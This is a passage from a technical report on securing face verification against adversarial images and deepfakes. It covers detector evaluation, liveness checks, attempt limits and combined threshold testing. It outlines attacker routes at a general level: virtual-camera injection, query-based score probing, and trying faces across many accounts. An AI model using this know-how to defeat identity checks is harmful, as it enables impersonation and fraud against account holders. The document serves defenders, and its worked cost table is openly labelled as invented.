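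A theoretical result gives reason to doubt very strong claims for any such method. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a reliable detector could in principle build a reliable classifier. If a system never declines a normal picture, and either declines or correctly classifies any picture within a distance ε of a normal one, it can be used to classify pictures that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2. The classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until the system accepts one, then uses that answer. The search always succeeds because the unaltered original is within range, and the answer is correct because the accepted picture is at most ε from the original.

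No computer could carry out this search, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it does provide a way to check published claims. Researchers have worked for years on classifiers that resist alteration and have made slow progress. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any they have built, the detector's tests were probably too easy. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and 12 failed. The argument doesn't depend on what the classes are, so it should also apply to face verification, where the classes are "same person" and "different people".

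Stutz and colleagues' method is hard to apply to face recognition. It spreads the model's confidence over a fixed list of classes, but a face recognition model has no such list because customers enrol new people all the time. The nearest equivalent would be to train the model to give altered pictures a vector far from everyone's, so that no score reached the threshold.

Abstaining on altered pictures would stop impersonation, but it would also let every evader avoid a match. A bank could accept this at log-in, where refusing to answer on an altered picture does no harm. In the visa search described earlier, the software would have to report "altered picture" separately from "no match" so that an officer could investigate.

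## Deepfake detectors, liveness checks and query limits

A service can report "altered picture" separately from "no match" only if it checks the picture with something besides the match score. The score measures likeness, so a good face swap scores high. A second signal helps only if it tends to differ between a genuine photograph and a fake with the same match score.

Liveness checks can supply such a signal, and so can deepfake detectors, which search an image for traces that generative models leave. The system's owner can also limit how often anyone may query the system, which requires no judgement about the image.

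### A detector in front of the celebrity services

In *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?*, Tariq and colleagues proposed putting a deepfake detector in front of the three celebrity services to let through only pictures it classed as genuine. They evaluated three set-ups: a single detection model, several models that all had to agree, and a stacked ensemble, in which another model learns to combine the others' outputs.

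The stacked ensemble was the most accurate, at 98.2%, and the reported non-targeted success rate against Naver fell from 99.6% to 1.79%. The 1.79% figure is the undefended rate multiplied by the detector's 1.8% error rate. The next table shows the same calculation for three of the undefended rates.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Amazon, targeted (28.0% undefended) | Microsoft, targeted (33.1%) | Naver, non-targeted (99.6%) |
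|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 97.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| All models must agree | 85.8% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| Stacked ensemble | 98.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

All 18 published rates for the combined datasets match this calculation to within rounding, but the Amazon and Microsoft figures for VoxCelebTH, one of the five datasets, do not. Tariq and colleagues therefore probably calculated most of the defended rates instead of sending the fakes that passed the detector to the services.

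The multiplication assumes that the detector and the service make independent errors. They may not, because a high-quality fake could be both harder to detect and easier to match. If the detector missed 1.8% of fakes, and all of these were among the 33.1% that Microsoft's service matched to the intended celebrity, the targeted success rate would be 1.8%, three times the calculated 0.6%. The assumption hardly matters for Naver's non-targeted rate, because almost every fake succeeded there.

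The multiplication also uses the wrong error rate. Accuracy includes both missed fakes and genuine pictures wrongly flagged, but only missed fakes let an attacker through. If the test had 1,000 genuine pictures and 1,000 fakes, an accuracy of 98.2% would mean 36 errors, and the detector could have missed anywhere from none to 3.6% of the fakes.

This problem is clearest for the set-up in which all the models had to agree. Tariq and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to false positives, which in fake detection normally means genuine pictures flagged as fake. These errors annoy customers but don't let attackers in. If they caused most of the 14.2% error rate, far fewer than 14.1% of the fakes would have got through to Naver, and the set-up that looks worst in the table might be the safest of the three against attack.

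The defence probably blocked most of the fakes in the study. But the exact rates were not measured on a working system, and they hold only if the detector performs as well on an attacker's fakes as it did in the test.

### Fakes unlike the training data

Detectors often do much worse on new fakes. Researchers usually measure a detector's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine picture. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

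*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of videos, audio and images that people flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or on the free checking site TrueMedia.org. On this data, the AUC of open-source detectors was on average 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. One image detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.53.

Commercial detectors did better, but the best accuracy was only 82% on images and 78% on videos. Almost everything the best image detector flagged was fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Trained human labellers disagreed on less than 10% of the items they checked twice, so Chandra and colleagues argue that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy.

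Some of the gap between open-source and commercial products came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one open-source approach's accuracy on the same benchmark by 18 points, to 81%, by adjusting its training settings. A company may be able to use an open-source detector instead of buying a commercial one, but it needs recent fakes to train it on.

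Deepfake detectors that work on one set of fakes can fail on those from newer generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on videos of people speaking, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detector that did best on a newer collection of face swaps and talking faces had an AUC of 0.94 on that collection but 0.50 on the *DF26* videos. The best of the nine on the *DF26* videos had an average AUC of 0.73 across the seven generators.

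Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on videos from one new generator. Its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on xAI's Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo, though none of the training videos came from either. On Kling, another unseen generator, its AUC stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on a different generator's videos lowered the average AUC. Developers therefore cannot assume that retraining a detector on one generator's videos will help it detect videos from others.

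These videos were fully synthetic, not face swaps, so the figures do not measure how often a detector would miss a swap at a bank. The closest case to impersonation is when a generator animates a real picture of someone. Both people and detectors had more difficulty recognizing these videos as synthetic than videos generated from text.

One reason for such collapses is shortcut learning, in which a detector learns a feature that happens to separate real from fake pictures in one collection, such as how the files were compressed. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) points to evidence that shortcuts explain much of the apparent progress on benchmarks. A detector that scores 98% on familiar fakes may therefore have very little general ability to recognise fakes.

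Human reviewers are not a dependable substitute. In Shykula and colleagues' study, volunteers recognised 53% of the new fakes and wrongly called 24% of genuine videos fake. They also labelled only 19 of 38 older face swaps made with SimSwap as fake. SimSwap is one of the two methods that also fooled the commercial face comparison services. But the volunteers watched silent five-second clips, and a trained reviewer with more time might do better.

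People and detectors do not always fail on the same fakes. Volunteers caught only 25% of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 had animated from real pictures, and they called genuine clips fake at about the same rate. Three of the detectors had an AUC of about 0.8 or more on the same clips. Using people and detectors together may therefore catch more fakes than using either alone.

An identity check also has an enrolled photograph of the person, which a social media platform lacks. In *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, Amada, Kakizaki and Miyagawa (2025) present a detector that uses this photograph. It converts the video into a series of face vectors and looks for inconsistencies over time, since a swap may not hold the identity as steadily as a real face does. It also measures how far these vectors are from the vector of the enrolled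 photograph. The researchers report that it detects both swaps and reenactments and copes with kinds of image degradation it had not seen in training, though coping with new degradation does not establish that it would detect fakes from unfamiliar generators.

### False alarms and the detector's threshold

A detector returns a score, and someone has to choose the value at which a picture counts as fake. The trade-off is the same as for the match threshold, since a stricter setting catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more honest customers.

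In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran five commercial detectors on 79 fake and 21 real images, chosen to be difficult. They converted every vendor's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.5 or more as fake.

| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 98.7% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
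| Hive | 0.90 | 30.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 83.5% | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25.3% | 0 of 21 |

TruthScan ranked fakes above real images slightly more reliably than Reality Defender, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught fewer than half as many fakes. A lower threshold would probably suit it better. TruthScan also returns its own verdict, which Deshmukh and colleagues did not use, so a customer who relied on that verdict might see different results.

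Neural Defend's detector caught nearly all the fakes in its test, but if fakes are rare, most of the pictures it flags would be genuine. If one picture in 100 is fake, 10,000 pictures include 100 fakes and 9,900 genuine ones. At the rates in the table, the detector would catch 99 of the fakes and flag about 1,410 genuine pictures, so only one flagged picture in 15 would be fake. The true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%, because the test included only 21 real images.

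The choice of pictures used to set the threshold can change the false alarm rate even more. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve open-source detectors on 9,115 smartphone photographs, setting each detector's threshold at the point where it missed fakes as often as it flagged genuine pictures. One of them, UnivFD, uses the approach that Castaneda and colleagues later retuned. It flagged 0.2% of the photographs when its threshold was chosen on older generated images and 39.1% when it was chosen on recent ones.

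At the first setting, UnivFD caught almost none of the recent fakes, so its few false alarms are not an advantage. When von Stryk and Keuper allowed each detector to flag 5% of genuine pictures in a recent benchmark, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. The benchmark's fakes were AI-generated images of all kinds, and most of its phones predated 2021, so the rates would differ for selfies at a bank. But a bank that set its detector's threshold on an old test set could also see almost no false alarms because the detector was flagging almost nothing, including fakes.

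### Liveness checks

Detectors can analyse any picture, but an identity check can also control how the user takes it. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* (November 2023) describes a check in which the user moves their face into an oval on the screen and holds still while the device displays a series of coloured lights. The service checks the video for signs of a spoof and returns a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means a genuine user, and the customer sets the threshold. Microsoft's liveness check also uses the device's screen to change the lighting on the face.

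Amazon's service then returns the sharpest frame for comparison with the enrolled photograph. The match and the liveness check therefore apply to the same face, which stops someone from passing the check in person and then uploading a picture of someone else. This safeguard does not protect the enrolled photograph. In the dating-app test described earlier, a real person passed the live check, but the profile picture showed a false face.

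AWS distinguishes presentation attacks from injection attacks. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the software, for example through a virtual camera, a program that the device treats as a real camera. Either attack can use deepfake video, but injection avoids the glare and blur of filming a screen.

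The published tests cover only the first route. iBeta carried out two levels of testing on Amazon's check at a threshold of 50.

| Test | Materials | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Printed photos, 3D masks, photos on phones, videos on laptops | 0 of 900 | 0 of 300 |
| Level 2 | Silicone, latex, contoured and 3D-printed masks, 3D animation | 0 of 750 | 0 of 250 |

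These are strong results for masks and photographs, but with no errors in 900 attempts, the actual rate of accepting attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%. With 300 genuine users tested, the actual rate of wrongly rejecting people could be as high as 1%. Microsoft reports that its liveness check conforms to the same standard at both levels, but gives no error rates.

AWS suggests a threshold of 80 or 90 instead of 50 for sophisticated injection attacks, including deepfakes, but publishes no error rates at those settings. It warns that bright sunlight can hide the coloured reflections and cause more rejections of genuine users, so it suggests 50 or 60 for outdoor use. A customer with users outdoors therefore cannot follow both recommendations. AWS's requirements also prohibit virtual cameras, but this protects a customer only to the extent that the software can detect them.

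*Seeing is Living*, an independent 2022 security study, found that commercial liveness services and many applications that relied on them were vulnerable to deepfakes. Its attack, tailored to the services, raised success rates by up to 70%, and the vendors confirmed the findings. The study predates Amazon's document, and the services have probably changed since.

Some services ask the user to perform a gesture, on the theory that a face swap will show errors when it reproduces an unusual pose or a partly covered face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) reports a test of this in 108 live sessions, in which six people impersonated 24 identities using two real-time swapping tools and a virtual camera. Some gestures improved detection, but others helped little or not at all. Six people are too few to rank gestures reliably, but the results give customers a reason to ask vendors which gestures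 they have tested against current swaps.

### Limits on attempts and scores

An attacker with many tries can beat a check that usually works. Microsoft recommends that developers give each liveness session a token that allows only a few attempts. A user who runs out needs a new token, and the service can reassess the risk before issuing one. Developers can also attach an identifier to related attempts. After too many abusive attempts, the Face API blocks new sessions for that identifier, and Microsoft advises having a person review the case before lifting the block.

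A low limit blocks few honest customers who would pass with more attempts. Suppose 2% of 100,000 honest customers fail their first attempt. Half of them have a lasting problem, such as an old enrolled photograph, and will always fail. The other 1,000 failed by chance, since any customer without a lasting problem has about a 1% chance of failing each attempt. A limit of two attempts would block about 1,010 honest customers, about ten more than a limit of ten attempts. Nearly everyone blocked would need a different route anyway, such as the fallbacks discussed earlier.

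The harder decision is what to count. An attacker can get around a per-device limit by switching devices, or use up a per-account limit to lock the real owner out. Neither limit stops someone who tries a few pictures on each of many accounts. In the tests of faces that match unusually many people, 30 such faces matched 0.82% of victims at a threshold set for one false match in 10,000. If success grew in proportion to the number of tries, three faces would match about 0.08%, or eight accounts in every 10,000. A limit on total attempts from one network or device would catch this pattern, but it could also block an office where many people share a connection.

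Services can also reveal less about each failure. Microsoft's Face Check gives the application using it the exact match score when the user passes. When the user fails, Microsoft tells the application and the user only that the score did not meet the threshold.

If a system returns only "pass" or "fail" and withholds its scores, an attacker will find it much harder to tell whether a change has helped. The 2026 attack that beat Rekognition at a threshold of 99 used up to 100 scores for each victim. The 2019 attack on Tencent's face verification needed only pass-or-fail answers, but it used up to 10,000 queries for each pair of photographs. Withholding scores and limiting attempts therefore work best together, since a limit of a few attempts matters much more to an attacker who needs thousands.

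Hiding the score also deprives honest users of feedback. Someone who scored 69 against a threshold of 70 gets the same message as an intruder who scored 5, and cannot tell whether to move to better light or replace an old photograph. The service can still help by describing faults in the submitted picture. Microsoft's face detection flags problems with lighting, blur, head angle and anything covering the face, and an application can pass these on to the user without revealing how closely the face matches the victim's.

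An attacker can avoid all of these limits by running tests on a separate account with the same vendor, using a photograph of the victim from the internet. Such tests are cheap, as the ACLU's was. The vendor would have to notice the pattern, because the bank would see only the final attempt. That attempt may still fail, since the enrolled photograph differs from the one used in the tests.

### Testing both thresholds together

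An owner who adds a detector or a liveness check has two thresholds to set, and testing them separately can give misleading results. The standard measure for the combined system is the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR). It comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard behind iBeta's liveness tests:

IAPMR = (attacks that the whole system accepts as the target) / (attacks attempted)

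Testers calculate it separately for each kind of fake, because an average would hide the kind that fools the detector most often. The standard covers attacks shown to the camera, but the same calculation works for injected video.

Suppose a bank tests its login system with genuine users trying to log in to their own accounts, strangers trying to log in to other people's accounts with their own faces, and testers submitting face swaps of account holders. Half the swaps come from a tool whose output the developer used to train the detector, and half from a new tool. Each login attempt must reach both the match threshold and an authenticity threshold, on a scale where 100 means certainly genuine. All the figures are invented, including the error rates for matching alone, which come from the earlier test.

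| Match threshold | Authenticity threshold | Genuine users accepted | Strangers accepted (FMR) | IAPMR, familiar swaps | IAPMR, new swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | None | 99.2% | 1% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 80 | None | 98.0% | 0.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 90 | None | 94.0% | 0.01% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 70 | 50 | 97.4% | 0.98% | 29.4% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50 | 96.4% | 0.098% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| 90 | 50 | 92.8% | 0.0098% | 24.0% | 51.0% |
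| 70 | 90 | 89.5% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 38.8% |
| 80 | 90 | 88.6% | 0.09% | 7.7% | 37.2% |
| 90 | 90 | 85.5% | 0.009% | 6.8% | 30.0% |

If the bank starts with a match threshold of 80 and no second check, raising the threshold to 90 would lose it 4% of its genuine users and reduce the IAPMR from 90% to 70%. Keeping the threshold at 80 and adding an authenticity threshold of 50 would lose it only 1.6% of genuine users and reduce the IAPMR for familiar swaps to 28.5%. The authenticity check barely affects the strangers, who are submitting real pictures of themselves, so only the match threshold keeps them out.

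The bank can calculate the cost of these results from its earlier figures of $5,000 for each impostor accepted and $2 for each customer rejected. Suppose 100 of 100,000 log-ins come from impostors and 30 of those 100 use familiar swaps. With no second check, the total cost is about $139,000 at a match threshold of 80 and $117,000 at 90. With a match threshold of 80 and an authenticity threshold of 90, the cost is about $35,000, the lowest of the nine combinations.

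If the 30 swaps come from the new tool, that combination costs about $79,000, and raising both thresholds to 90 becomes slightly cheaper, at $74,000. A weak detector makes a high match threshold more valuable. The bank can't know which tool attackers will use, so it would have to weigh both columns and repeat the test as new tools appear.

A looser setting makes sense when attacks are rarer. At a match threshold of 80, an authenticity threshold of 50 is worth using once about 1 in 100,000 log-ins is a familiar swap. Raising the authenticity threshold to 90 is worthwhile only if at least 15 in 100,000 are.

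The table comes from counting the attempts that passed both checks, not from multiplying the two pass rates. Suppose the authenticity threshold of 50 passes 30% of familiar swaps on its own. Multiplying that by the 70% that pass a match threshold of 90 would give an IAPMR of 21%, but counting gives 24%, because the swaps that passed the detector were also better likenesses. The published defence of the celebrity services does not include such a count.

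To avoid the weaknesses of the earlier swap tests, the bank should use many different people and compare each swap with a photograph other than the one used to make it. It should send the swaps by the route an attacker would use. It should also include pictures computed to score high, since a detector trained on face swaps may not recognise them.

The IAPMR is a rate per attempt, so the bank has to choose its limit on attempts together with its two thresholds. At the setting with an IAPMR of 7.7%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 55% chance of getting in.
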